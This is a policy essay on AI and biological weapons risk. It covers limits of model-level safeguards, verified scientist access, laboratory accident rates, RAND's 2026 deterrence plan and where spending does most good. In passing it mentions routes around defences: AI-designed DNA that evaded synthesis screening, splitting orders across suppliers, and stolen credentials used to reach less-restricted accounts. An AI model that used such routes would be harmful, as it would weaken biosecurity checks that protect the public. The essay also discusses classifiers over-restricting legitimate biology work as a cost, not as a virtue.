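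A few months' delay helps defenders more when they have something to finish, such as a vaccine or a system for checking DNA orders. It matters much less to a state. The Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk needed five years to make an anthrax weapon that colleagues had already developed, and getting a useful model three months later would make little difference to a programme that long.

Safeguards on closed models can keep novices from getting dangerous help for a few months, if closed models have abilities that open-weight ones lack. They will not do so for years unless the developers of the best open-weight models also remove dangerous abilities or stop publishing their weights. Whether novices can get around the safeguards matters less for the models researchers have tested so far, because those models gave novices little help in the laboratory.

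### Switching to guns and bombs

Someone who cannot get help with biology may choose a conventional weapon instead, as most terrorists already do. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler found that bombings made up more than half of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2021. Many terrorism specialists have long urged governments to pay more attention to conventional weapons than to biological, chemical or nuclear ones. Most terrorist use of AI will probably involve conventional weapons too. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven kinds of misuse, including conventional weapons development.

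Bombs and guns cannot spread by themselves, so each attack reaches a limited number of people. The gun and bomb attacks in Mumbai in 2008 killed 175 people, and the hijackings of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000. If an attacker who could have caused an epidemic with 2.5 million deaths (Righetti's central figure) carried out an attack like Mumbai instead, the death toll would fall by a factor of about 14,000.

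However, a novice's biological attack would very likely fail, and conventional attacks succeed much more often. If an attack on the scale of Mumbai were certain to succeed, a biological attempt would need a greater than 1 in 14,000 chance of starting the epidemic to cause more expected deaths. For an attack on the scale of 11 September, the threshold would be about 1 in 830.

So if a blocked attacker turns to conventional weapons, the expected harm falls greatly when they had a realistic chance of starting an epidemic. It can rise when they had almost no chance of starting one, or when they were planning to use a poison or a disease that does not spread. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, became deadlier when it switched from bacteria to sarin.

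Safeguards on biology therefore do the most good when they stop the few people who could succeed with a contagious disease. The rest would fail with or without a chatbot, and the danger is that a refusal keeps them from wasting months on a virus, time they could spend on another kind of attack. Enders and Sandler made a related argument about terrorism in general in 2001. They wrote that governments should try to push attackers toward less harmful methods, but also cut terrorists' resources and improve intelligence, which make every method harder.

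## Verified access for scientists, insiders and laboratory accidents

Most people who encounter a biology safeguard are presumably patients, students and scientists who mean no harm. Safeguards became a greater obstacle for scientists in 2026, when Anthropic extended its restrictions from novices' questions about known weapons to most professional biology. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer some of the restricted help to scientists whose identity and workplace they have checked. These checks exclude most lone actors but admit trained people with laboratories, including any insiders and everyone who could cause a laboratory accident.

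### What Claude Fable 5 withholds

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a classifier sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says this was because Fable 5 outperformed experts on some highly complex biology tasks and could give a malicious user help they would not find anywhere else. Anthropic could have delayed the launch until it had a more precise classifier, but everyone else would have waited weeks or months for the model.

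In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, with advice from inside and outside the company, and retrained it. In the company's tests, the new version diverted about 85% fewer requests. The change mainly helped people asking about symptoms, test results or school biology. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that scientists can't yet use Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development.

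How much those scientists lose depends on how far Opus lags behind Fable. On a broad test of scientific work, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 52.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29% for Opus 5. The gap between two later models was much smaller on a protein design test. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 85.1% for Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, and 82.6% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic switched off Opus's safeguards for that test, which ordinary users can't do.

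The same comparison applies to anyone with bad intentions. Opus 5 was good enough to draft the orthopoxvirus grant application described earlier, so diverting a state laboratory's requests to Opus 5 reduces the help the laboratory gets but doesn't end it.

### What scientists say it costs them

The launch of Fable 5 drew a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that it rerouted questions about biological and chemical research, as pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported. Anthropic has since offered scientists a discounted plan and up to $50,000 in credits per project. But according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, those working in biology and chemistry could still use only Opus-class models. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can cause “high friction” for some researchers doing beneficial work.

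SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score lower than older ones from the same family because they refuse risky biology tasks. A newer model can therefore be less useful to a virologist than its predecessor. But the best models' scores have kept rising, even with refusals counted as failures.

None of this measures how many projects the restrictions delayed or stopped. A scientist who gives up on Claude may lose an afternoon, or may switch to an open-weight model and lose almost nothing. If the scientist switches, the main effect of the restrictions is that no company can see the work. The scientist could also use specialised design tools. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of leading AI tools for biology, which found that 61.5% of those rated potentially dangerous were fully open source.

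### Why a classifier cannot judge intent

A classifier works from what a person writes, and a vaccine developer and a weapons developer may write the same thing. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a blood pressure drug, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Chan and colleagues describe an even closer overlap. Researchers took a drug discovery program that avoided toxic molecules and changed only that goal, so that it searched for them instead. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidate poisons.

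Anthropic decided after the two toxin cases that classifiers were not enough. It now wants to judge the user as well as the request, using information about the account and institution, and to keep records that would reveal misuse over time.

Knowing where someone works shows that they are probably competent, have a plausible reason to ask and have an employer who can answer for them, but it is much weaker evidence of what they intend. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's report was also affiliated with a credible institution.

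### Who gets in, and on what terms

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted users access to Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development. It also covers some Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and enrolled the first participants around the release of Fable 5.1, when Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. By November 2026, life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.2.

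The government has approved access as well as given advice. After export controls affected Mythos 5, Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations only once officials had approved it.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of the company's services to selected institutions with service agreements. OpenAI considers an applicant's governance and safety, including its biosafety and security controls, so the check covers both preventing accidents in legitimate research (biosafety) and preventing deliberate misuse (biosecurity).

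For verified users, Anthropic relaxes only the safeguards that obstruct professional biology. A scientist who also wanted help with advanced hacking would have to apply to a separate programme.

By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days so that it can monitor for misuse. The chikungunya platform shows why such records matter, because it used a service that stored no data, which hid what its customers were asking. But drug companies do not want to leave secret research on someone else's computers. Anthropic is therefore introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the records on the customer's own cloud infrastructure and checks them automatically. Anthropic says that, by default, the customer does any human review.

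These terms exclude most novices, people working alone without an institution, and users in countries Anthropic does not serve. They can also exclude honest scientists at small or foreign laboratories. Some excluded users will try to borrow an approved account. Anthropic has found that resellers often use credentials stolen from legitimate companies, and an account with fewer biology restrictions would presumably be worth more to them.

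### Insiders among the verified

An application from the Army laboratory where Bruce Ivins worked would look excellent. Better background checks can't do much about such insiders because would-be attackers are so rare. Suppose that 50,000 scientists have access and that each has a three-in-ten-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year, which is Righetti's estimate for people with laboratory doctorates. We would then expect one attempt about every 67 years. A check that caught half of the would-be attackers and wrongly rejected 1% of honest applicants would turn away about 500 honest scientists and prevent one attempt every 133 years on average. That might still be worth doing if one attempt could kill millions, but the company would almost certainly never find out whether its check worked.

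Righetti's figures also give a rough estimate of the added risk from letting these people in. In the earlier calculation, lone actors posed a 0.16% annual risk of an epidemic if AI helped none of them, and 0.28% if it helped only those with the doctorate. Giving all of them unmonitored access would add 0.12 percentage points, or about 3,000 expected deaths a year at 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. Admitting one in five would add about 600, if people with bad intentions were no more likely than others to apply. The estimate depends on Righetti's assumption that AI doubles the risk from this group. If open-weight models already give them most of that help, verified access adds less.

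Monitoring should reduce the risk of insiders misusing verified access, since their accounts leave a record under a real name. Colleagues are well placed to review that record because they know what the project is supposed to involve and would notice questions about an unrelated virus. But an institution hiding a weapons programme would be reviewing its own conversations. Messages are also kept for only thirty days, so an investigator who became suspicious late in a project lasting months might find only the most recent ones, unless an automated check had flagged and saved earlier messages.

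### How often laboratories infect people

To estimate how often laboratory accidents happen, researchers need to know how many people were infected in a laboratory and how much work the laboratories did, but they seldom know both.

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) uses two sets of American records from laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. From 2004 to 2010, laboratories working with the most tightly regulated pathogens reported four infections in fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of at least 0.2% per laboratory per year. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, staff had three infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003, or about one for every hundred years of full-time work.

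At the first rate, a laboratory with five full-time workers would average about one infection every 500 years, compared with one every 20 years at the second. Seven infections is a small sample, but chance alone probably does not explain so large a gap. The pathogens, period and completeness of reporting may all have differed.

Stuart Blacksell and colleagues (2024), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, found published reports of 309 people infected in laboratories, eight of whom died. Half had caught one type of salmonella. The review also found 16 pathogen escapes from laboratories. These counts can't be converted into a worldwide rate because nobody knows how many laboratory workers there were in those years. The review also relied on journals and news reports, which miss most minor cases. A worker with a mild fever may never take a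 test, or may keep quiet to avoid blame.

Most laboratory infections stop with the worker, but some spread. In 2004, researchers at a Beijing institute caught SARS, and the outbreak that followed killed the mother of one of them. Production sites can infect many more people. In 2019, a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used out-of-date disinfectant and released brucella bacteria into the air, and more than 10,000 people later tested positive. Brucellosis rarely passes between people, which limited the harm.

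Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that a laboratory making new, easily spread strains of influenza has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year. They multiplied the 0.2% infection rate by a 5% to 60% chance that one infection would spread widely. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who had done such experiments with bird flu, replied in 2015 that his laboratory's extra precautions reduced the risk to less than one pandemic in billions of years.

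Fouchier was right that an average rate can overstate the risk at an unusually careful laboratory. But a figure that small is correct only if the precautions fail independently, and one mistake can defeat several at once. In 2014 staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent another laboratory what they thought was a mild bird flu virus, but they had contaminated it with the much deadlier H5N1. Nobody fell ill, but containment rules give little protection to people who don't know which virus they are handling.

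### When more research outweighs safer research

The expected number of laboratory infections is the number of risky experiments multiplied by the chance that each one infects someone. AI can change both. If it multiplies the number of experiments by g and the risk of each by r, the expected number of infections is multiplied by g × r. The next table uses invented figures.

| Situation | Risky experiments per year | Chance of infection in each | Expected infections per year |
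|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 0.020% | 0.20 |
| Each experiment is 30% safer | 1,000 | 0.014% | 0.14 |
| 30% safer, but twice as many | 2,000 | 0.014% | 0.28 |
| 30% safer, plus 500 by inexperienced newcomers | 1,500 | 0.014% or 0.1% | 0.64 |

If each experiment is 30% safer, expected infections still rise once the number of experiments grows by more than 43% (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). The last row has the most expected infections, although it has fewer experiments than the row above it. The newcomers in that row do a third of the work but account for 78% of the expected infections. They correspond to the under-resourced laboratories and hobbyists in the "gray zone" that worried Sudarshan and Hersman in the first section.

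AI gives laboratories reasons to do more work. It can write proposals quickly and lowers the cost of computer analysis. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 sped up seven open-source biology models enough to cut estimated computing costs by 30% to 60% on some large analyses. AI can also bring less experienced people into the work. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, a system that helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments.

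Other uses of AI reduce the danger of each experiment or the number needed. Robots can keep people away from the pathogen. BioMARS, a robotic system that Chan and colleagues also discuss, grew cells about as well as people do by hand and could detect errors in its own procedure. Better predictions mean fewer failed tests. In typical protein design, 10% to 15% of designs work, so a team tests seven to ten to find a good one. Nearly half of Mythos 5.1's designs worked, so about two tests would be enough on average. Testing such proteins is not especially dangerous, but better predictions about live viruses could reduce the number of tests in the same way. The total would not fall if teams responded by taking on four or five times as many projects.

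There is no good measurement of either effect, so it is unclear whether AI has made laboratory accidents more or less likely overall.

### Rules that reach accidents

Safeguards against malicious use do little to prevent accidents. The broad restrictions on Fable 5 are a partial exception, because they also hinder legitimate scientists who want to make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic noted that the bird flu research it found could have led to a serious accident. Verified access restores some of the help that these restrictions remove. Restrictions can also make a laboratory less safe if a technician who asks about a spill of live virus gets a weaker model because the question concerns virology.

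OpenAI's review of a laboratory's biosafety controls gives a careless laboratory a reason to improve. A company could go further by requiring verified users to report accidents and near misses. Such conditions would work only while the restricted model was clearly better than the alternatives, because a laboratory that disliked the conditions could download an open-weight model instead.

Laws and funding rules have a more direct effect because they apply whether or not a laboratory uses AI. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register, accept inspections and report releases, and the government checks the backgrounds of staff who handle the pathogens. These rules address insiders and accidents. Training, staff vaccination, better containment and weakened strains lower the risk of each experiment.

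Research funders can also reduce the number of risky experiments by refusing to pay for the worst ones. In May 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had a new oversight policy. But a funding ban does not bind other governments or companies that use their own money. None of these rules would have made much difference at Sverdlovsk, where the military ran the plant in secret.

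### What access gives in return

The best argument for verified access is that vaccines, treatments and early detection reduce the harm from every source, whether a state, a lone scientist, an accident or nature. Chan and colleagues report that during the COVID-19 pandemic researchers used AI models of proteins to predict how the virus would evade immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Another model helped design versions of a bird flu protein that laboratory tests confirmed were more stable.

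One of the targets for Mythos 5.1's protein designs was part of Nipah, a virus that often kills the people it infects. The model's design attached about ten times as tightly as the best competition entries aimed at the same site, though an entry aimed at a different part of the virus did about as well. Tight attachment is an early step toward a drug, but safety trials and manufacturing still take time, and a better chatbot shortens them much less than it shortens design.

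Even a small reduction in pandemic deaths could outweigh the insider risk. CNAS estimated that COVID-19 caused nearly 29 million deaths. If a pandemic on that scale came once every 50 years, it would kill an average of about 580,000 people a year, and research that lowered the toll by 0.5% would save about 2,900 lives a year. That roughly matches the 3,000 deaths expected from giving everyone with a laboratory doctorate unmonitored access. The comparison leaves out any additional accidents and attributes the whole reduction to restricted models, although Opus or an open-weight model might have produced much of it.

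It also matters which countries' scientists get this help, because those near the start of an outbreak may be the first to recognise it, and many work outside the United States. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to extend Mythos to international partners.

AI companies can set different access terms for different kinds of biological work. Many drug and vaccine developers could use help designing proteins, but far fewer need help making a live virus spread more easily. Such virus work carries the greatest danger from both insiders and accidents, and a company could withhold help with it from most verified users without losing much of the medical benefit.

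## RAND's 2026 plan: block weak actors, deter states

Access checks, classifiers and the other measures that AI companies control do little to stop a government with its own scientists, laboratories and computers. In August 2026 RAND published *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a paper led by Steph Guerra. It proposes keeping weak attackers away from dangerous information and materials, and convincing states that an attack would fail or bring retaliation. This is the policy analysis behind the ScholarPeer summary mentioned in the first section.

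### Disasters ten times the size of COVID-19

The plan covers only events at least about ten times the scale of COVID-19. If scale means deaths, the threshold is about 290 million, based on CNAS's estimate of nearly 29 million deaths from COVID-19. That is more than a hundred times Righetti's central figure for an epidemic started by a lone actor. No biological weapon on record has killed nearly that many people, and only a contagious disease plausibly could.

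If Montague is right that only well-resourced actors could make a new organism capable of a global catastrophe, novices matter less for that risk than for smaller epidemics. But a state that could make such an organism would have little reason to release it, since it would probably kill many of the state's own people. A state might still keep one as a threat of last resort, and then lose control of it by accident.

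RAND's 2026 plan describes several ways AI could help an attacker. According to ScholarPeer, a general-purpose model could stand in for a specialist consultant, and biological design software could let a team work through versions of a pathogen faster on a computer, where fewer controls may apply. The same software could propose DNA that works like a known threat but does not resemble it. Companies that make DNA to order mostly compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. Researchers showed that some AI-designed variants got past this check, then patched the gap.

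Guerra (2026) thinks there is still time to prepare. *Newly created viruses are a warning* discusses an experiment, reported in *Science* that August, in which scientists used AI to design new, working viruses. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and the scientists had excellent laboratories and had to design and test hundreds of candidates. Guerra judged that AI models could not yet design viruses that infect humans.

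### Why some attackers are easier to deter than to block

RAND sorted possible attackers into six profiles, ranging from an individual or small group with few resources to a "near-peer" state, whose AI and biological research come close to America's. Ideologically driven groups are hard to deter but fairly easy to disrupt. Deterrence works better against states, which are hard to disrupt.

A simple inequality helps explain the difference. An attacker who weighs gains against losses will attack if

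s × G > a × C,

where s is the chance that the attack achieves its aim, G is what success is worth to the attacker, a is the chance that the victim identifies and punishes the attacker, and C is the cost of that punishment. Suppose that s is 0.5, G is 100, a is 0.2 and C is 200. The expected gain is then 50 and the expected punishment 40, so the attack looks worthwhile. Raising the chance of identification to 0.3 makes the expected punishment 60, which deters the attack. So does a vaccine or detection system that lowers the chance of success to 0.3, since the expected gain is then only 30.

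The threat of punishment barely deters someone who expects to die in the attack or welcomes the end of the world, so C is close to zero and getting better at identifying attackers would do almost nothing. The only option is to lower the chance of success, s. A state has far more to lose, so C is large, but its scientists don't need a chatbot or a commercial DNA supplier, so s is hard to lower by restricting either.

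Some attackers are hard both to block and to deter. ScholarPeer puts well-funded groups with states among the attackers that a defender mostly cannot block, although ideological groups in general are easier to disrupt. A wealthy organisation with an apocalyptic leader, like Aum Shinrikyo, could combine a state's resources with a lone attacker's indifference to punishment. In the example based on Sandberg and Nelson's model, such groups were the largest source of risk left after safeguards, so a plan divided between lone actors and states could be weakest against them.

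Accidents don't fit the division either, because nobody decides to have one.

### Where model-level safeguards fit

RAND's nine measures fall into four classes, which Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* describes as managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse, and deterring attackers. The table gives examples Guerra has discussed publicly. Its judgements about whom the measures stop are inferences from the evidence in earlier sections, not RAND's ratings.

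| Aim | Examples | Works best against | Works worst against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit information | Model-level safeguards, restricted access to data on viruses | Novices | Experts and states with their own data |
| Limit materials | Checks on DNA orders, customers and DNA-making machines | Novices and small groups | States, and anyone who already has the virus |
| Detect misuse | Warnings shared by AI companies, DNA suppliers and agencies | Groups that depend on several outside suppliers | Programmes that keep all their work in-house |
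| Deter | Early warning, tracing of outbreaks, rapid vaccines | States | Attackers who do not fear failure or punishment |

Model-level safeguards are therefore only part of one class of measures. Most of the examples in the table are what the Frontier Model Forum calls “societal safeguards”, which are measures outside the model and the service around it. AI companies can still strengthen these measures by sharing information and supporting defensive research.

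Restricting data addresses a problem that chatbot filters miss. AI models learn to design viruses from collections of laboratory-tested sequences, some of which include how deadly or contagious each virus was. Scientists often compile these collections to respond to outbreaks. Guerra told Axios that drug companies already keep much of their data private, and that open data and tools from universities are the greater concern. The proposed solution is tiered access, which would let legitimate scientists use the data most open to misuse. Like verified access to AI models, this could slow research.

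*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) also includes filters on the inputs and outputs of biological design tools among its priorities. These filters would work only where a company controls the tool, and the survey cited in the previous section found that most of the potentially dangerous tools were fully open source.

DNA screening is a further check on people who have already got past a chatbot's safeguards. Guerra wants American suppliers to verify every customer, record every order and compare it with known threats, and wants the same rules for machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. The heads of the leading AI companies endorsed a similar approach in June 2026. The Belfer Center at Harvard says existing US rules do not bind all private suppliers. An attacker could look for a careless company, or split an order so that no single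 supplier sees the whole sequence.

A layer of defence adds less protection when the other layers work well. Suppose that model-level safeguards, DNA screening and police detection each stop half of the novices who reach them. One in eight novices then gets through all three, compared with one in four without the model-level safeguards. Those safeguards therefore stop an additional eighth of all novices, whereas they would stop half if they were the only defence. They add more protection as long as DNA screening has large gaps.

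The calculation assumes the layers fail independently. A novice clever enough to fool a classifier may also be better at fooling a DNA supplier, so more than one in eight would probably get through. A state with its own DNA machines faces only the detection layer.

Sharing warnings could make detection much stronger. Suppose that one in a million customers is planning an attack, and that an AI company and a DNA supplier each flag half of the attackers and 1% of everyone else. If only the AI company has checked a customer and flagged them, the chance that they are an attacker is about 1 in 20,000. If both have flagged them, it is about 1 in 400. In practice the gain would be smaller because false alarms overlap, since an honest virologist both asks about viruses and orders virus DNA. Investigators would still be looking mostly at innocent people, though far fewer of them.

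### How to deter a state

A government can punish a biological attack only if it notices the outbreak, works out that it was deliberate and identifies who was responsible. A workshop at the Center for Global Security Research, part of the US government's Lawrence Livermore laboratory, therefore treated early detection and attribution as central to deterrence. According to its summary, CGSR (2026), attackers are widely expected to use biological weapons in secret. AI could help detect an outbreak, trace it and develop treatments quickly. Most of the technologies for a strong defence exist, but nobody has yet combined them into a working system.

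In 2024 there was little evident concern about whether America could deter a biological attack, but by 2026 the Pentagon was taking a renewed interest. National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence*, which draws on two workshops held in 2025, found that the United States had no complete strategy for deterring such an attack. A threat that a government has not worked out or communicated is unlikely to deter anyone.

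Deterrence by denial means convincing an attacker that an attack would achieve little. Tucker (2026) reported in *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it* that the US Army wants to be able to “deploy, fight, and win decisively in a bio-contested environment” by 2035. If protective equipment, vaccines and sensors let soldiers keep fighting, an enemy gains less by releasing a disease near their bases. Civilians are much harder to protect because they do not carry masks and are not under orders.

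A potential attacker must also believe that the defence works. Guerra argues that governments should demonstrate this by responding quickly to natural outbreaks anywhere in the world, and gives the example of an international coalition that funded a fast-track vaccine for an Ebola outbreak in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Quick responses would save lives whether or not they deterred an attack. A slow or chaotic response could persuade a potential attacker that the defence is weak, and every government was able to see how well its rivals coped with COVID-19.

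RAND's plan focuses on preventing a release rather than dealing with the consequences, so it treats preparedness mainly as a deterrent. This leaves out much of the value of preparedness, because a vaccine that fails to deter an attack can still protect people from it.

### Secrecy, proxies and doubtful evidence

Even severe punishment is less likely to deter a state that expects to hide its role. In the earlier example, lowering the chance of identification from 0.3 to 0.15 cuts the expected punishment from 60 to 30, and the attack looks worthwhile again.

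Biological attacks can be unusually hard to trace. Doctors may first notice a contagious disease weeks after its release and far from where it began. If the attacker used a natural strain, its genome may contain no sign of engineering. Even good genetic evidence may identify only the laboratory that once held the strain. It can't show whether a government ordered the release, an employee stole the virus or a technician caught it by accident.

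The anthrax investigation took nearly seven years and still left scientific doubts, and the origin of COVID-19 remains unsettled. A president deciding whether to retaliate would want an answer in days. Retaliating on weak evidence could mean attacking an innocent country, and another state might try to provoke such a mistake. But a government that waits for certainty may never respond, and potential attackers can work that out.

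Proxies make attribution harder still. If a state secretly gave a group trained staff and a virus, model-level safeguards and DNA screening would do little to stop the group, and the threat of punishment might not deter it. The arrangement would defeat both the blocking and the deterring halves of RAND's plan. It is probably rare, because the state would be taking a large risk: it could not control what the group did or be sure that nobody would talk.

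The Biological Weapons Convention gives investigators little help because it has no inspectors and no routine way to verify that members obey it. Negotiations on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has a permanent inspectorate.

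Inspecting for biological weapons would be difficult even with full political support. Vaccine makers and weapons makers can use the same fermenters, and a weapons programme can destroy a small stock of bacteria before inspectors arrive and grow a new one later. AI makes inspection harder because a team can do more of its design work on computers and leave less equipment to find. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, which reports on a 2025 workshop of about 25 experts, concluded that the Convention and similar norms predate current AI and do not suit the problems it raises.

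### Harvard's case for resilience

The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, published in August 2026, argues that traditional security frameworks are inadequate now that biology, AI and engineering are merging, and proposes a new framework of the same name. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, a former White House homeland security adviser, led the team that wrote it.

Punishment can deter only attackers who can be identified and have something to lose, while denial can deter only those who know about the defences and care whether the attack succeeds. As dangerous abilities spread to more people, fewer attackers will meet these conditions. A resilient country can keep hospitals and food supplies working during an outbreak and recover quickly. This may discourage an attacker who hopes to cause collapse. Even if it doesn't, resilience reduces the harm from the attack, as it would from a laboratory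 accident or a natural pandemic.

Resilience and denial both depend heavily on detection and vaccines, so the new name somewhat exaggerates the difference. The change matters mainly for how a government would judge its spending. A resilient health system is useful whether or not anyone attacks, while money spent on a purely deterrent measure is wasted if the attacker ignores it.

Participants in a series of RAND exercises, who played members of the US National Security Council during a biological crisis involving AI, came to a similar view. ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential* (2026), a summary of the exercises, says that containing advanced AI capabilities looked infeasible and that participants consistently favoured medical countermeasures and threat detection. The scenario began mid-crisis, which presumably made prevention look less useful than it would have years earlier.

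Current defences are far from resilient. The Belfer Center found that health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. Responsibility in the United States is also split among many agencies. War on the Rocks noted that the 2022 National Biodefense Strategy involves fifteen federal agencies, with the health department leading on pandemics and the Defense Department on weapons. When an outbreak starts, nobody may know whether a weapon caused it.

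A RAND analysis, summarised in the blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, concluded that biology currently favours the attacker, partly because a single pathogen that gets past defences could cause a catastrophe. Defenders' main advantage is access to money, laboratories and open science, while attackers have to work in secret. Cheaper biotechnology and AI could erode that advantage over weak attackers, and large state programmes already have much of the same access.

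### The criticism that AI companies watch the wrong attacker

Cassidy Nelson, co-author of the 2020 model, and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, think that AI safety work focuses too much on the “lone wolf virus terrorist” (Hersman and Nelson, 2026, *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*). They welcome companies' work on pandemics but say that states and terrorist groups receive far less attention.

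They also object to the choice of weapon. Testing whether a model can help someone make a contagious virus reveals little about sarin, explosives or a disease that does not spread, because the technical steps are different, so each needs its own test. They add that someone using AI to plan a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. Aum worked on both at the same time, so a company that noticed its chemical work might have uncovered its biological work too.

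RAND's plan addresses only part of this criticism. It profiles states and groups separately, but its threshold of ten COVID-19 pandemics excludes nearly every weapon that Hersman and Nelson say companies neglect.

AI companies have good reasons to begin with the lone attacker. A novice may depend on the model at every step, so a refusal can make a real difference, while a weapons programme can ask its own experts. Threats of retaliation do not deter a lone fanatic, so stopping one depends more on blocking. Governments can use spies, diplomats, sanctions and armed forces against other governments. On this view, the companies' focus on novices reflects what companies and governments can each do, and does not imply that states are harmless.

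This reply is convincing about what companies should work on first, but less so about what they can leave out. Anthropic's 2026 cases showed that scientists with links to states do use commercial models, so companies have some influence over them. Yet in February 2026 Anthropic still had not worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most to a well-resourced team. Hersman and Nelson suggest that such gaps exist because companies lack the classified intelligence needed to understand state programmes. Governments, in turn, lack the companies' knowledge of their own models and their records of suspicious use.

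Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which people with security clearances could examine both kinds of evidence. Against state programmes, such partnerships may be the most useful thing an AI company can offer, since they could help a government find a hidden programme even when a classifier can't stop it. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) sets out a research agenda that includes crisis management and deterrence.

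### When a small gain to a strong programme matters more

AI may add more danger by helping states than by helping novices, even if it helps novices much more in relative terms. In a hypothetical case, AI raises a novice's chance of success tenfold, from 0.001% to 0.01%, and a state's by a quarter, from 40% to 50%. The novice's chance rises by 0.009 percentage points and the state's by 10, over a thousand times as much.

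The comparison changes when it includes how many actors there are and how likely each is to attack. If 10,000 novices and five states each made one attempt, AI would add 0.9 expected successes by novices and 0.5 by states. If states were only a hundredth as likely to try, their figure would fall to 0.005. A state's attack would then have to be about 180 times as deadly for AI's help to states to cause as much expected harm as its help to novices. That is possible if novices can use only poisons or diseases that do not spread, but unlikely if both groups would start the same epidemic.

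A better weapon could also make a state more willing to use it. In the deterrence example, raising the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the expected gain from 50 to 70, so the threat of punishment, at 60, no longer deters the state. The more precise weapons that concern CNAS could have the same effect, since they would reduce the danger to the attacker's own people.

AI can also save a programme time. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) describes AI as shortening work that once required years of specialised expertise and expensive laboratories. Stepnogorsk took five years to adapt an existing anthrax weapon, which suggests how much time AI might save, although much of the delay involved practical skills that a language model may not supply. A faster programme would give foreign intelligence services less time to notice it.

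Companies that measure only how much a model helps novices will miss these effects. Testing whether a model helps states would require checking whether it removes the particular obstacle holding an expert team back. It could do so even if it raised the team's average performance only slightly.

### Where the next dollar should go

Vaccines, early detection and protective equipment reduce harm from every source, while most model-level safeguards mainly reduce the risk from novices. Which of these two approaches is more valuable depends largely on whether novices could cause the same disasters as states.

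In the invented example from the first section, a safeguard against novices lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.7%. General defences, by comparison, would reduce the deaths from every event by 10%.

| Assumption about deaths | Expected deaths per year with neither measure | Prevented by the novice safeguard | Prevented by general defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any event kills 2.5 million people | 25,000 | 7,500 | 2,500 |
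| State events are far deadlier than novice ones | 217 | 3 | 22 |

The safeguard prevents three times as many deaths as the general defences if novices can start the same epidemics as states, but the general defences prevent about seven times as many as the safeguard if novices cannot. The safeguard's figures assume that it removes three quarters of the novice risk. If AI helps novices only as much as the central estimate from Active Site's laboratory trial, the safeguard prevents about 2,400 deaths in the first row, roughly the same as the general defences.

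Natural disease strengthens the case for general defences. In the previous section's example of a COVID-scale pandemic every 50 years, a 10% reduction in deaths would save about 58,000 lives a year. A government could justify heavy spending on detection and vaccines even if it thought no state or terrorist would ever attack.

These defences are less adequate against the disasters RAND has in mind. Cutting 290 million deaths by a tenth would still leave 261 million, so preventing such an event is worth much more than reducing its death toll. General defences also need factories, trained staff and regular practice, and presumably cost far more than a classifier. The comparison above does not measure deaths prevented per dollar, which a budget should depend on.

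AI companies pay for their own classifiers, and blocked scientists bear some of the burden, while governments pay for most outbreak detection and vaccine stockpiles. A company that saved money by weakening its safeguards would not spend it on making vaccines. Governments can therefore move public money toward general defences without asking companies to protect their models less. They could also require safeguards by law rather than rely on voluntary company policies, which the Belfer Center warns are inconsistent and vulnerable to competitive pressure.

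Timing is another reason to do both. According to ScholarPeer, the hardest of RAND's measures would take more than four years to build. A company can change a classifier in weeks, but open-weight models trail closed ones by only about three or four months, so safeguards on closed models alone cannot hold back dangerous abilities long enough to finish the rest of the plan.

Several of RAND's measures are also weaker if the United States acts alone, because an attacker refused by an American DNA supplier can try one abroad. Guerra wants coordination with China in particular. Vaccines, protective equipment and better hospitals would protect Americans even without that coordination, although an outbreak that began in another country would be easier to stop if that country reported it early.
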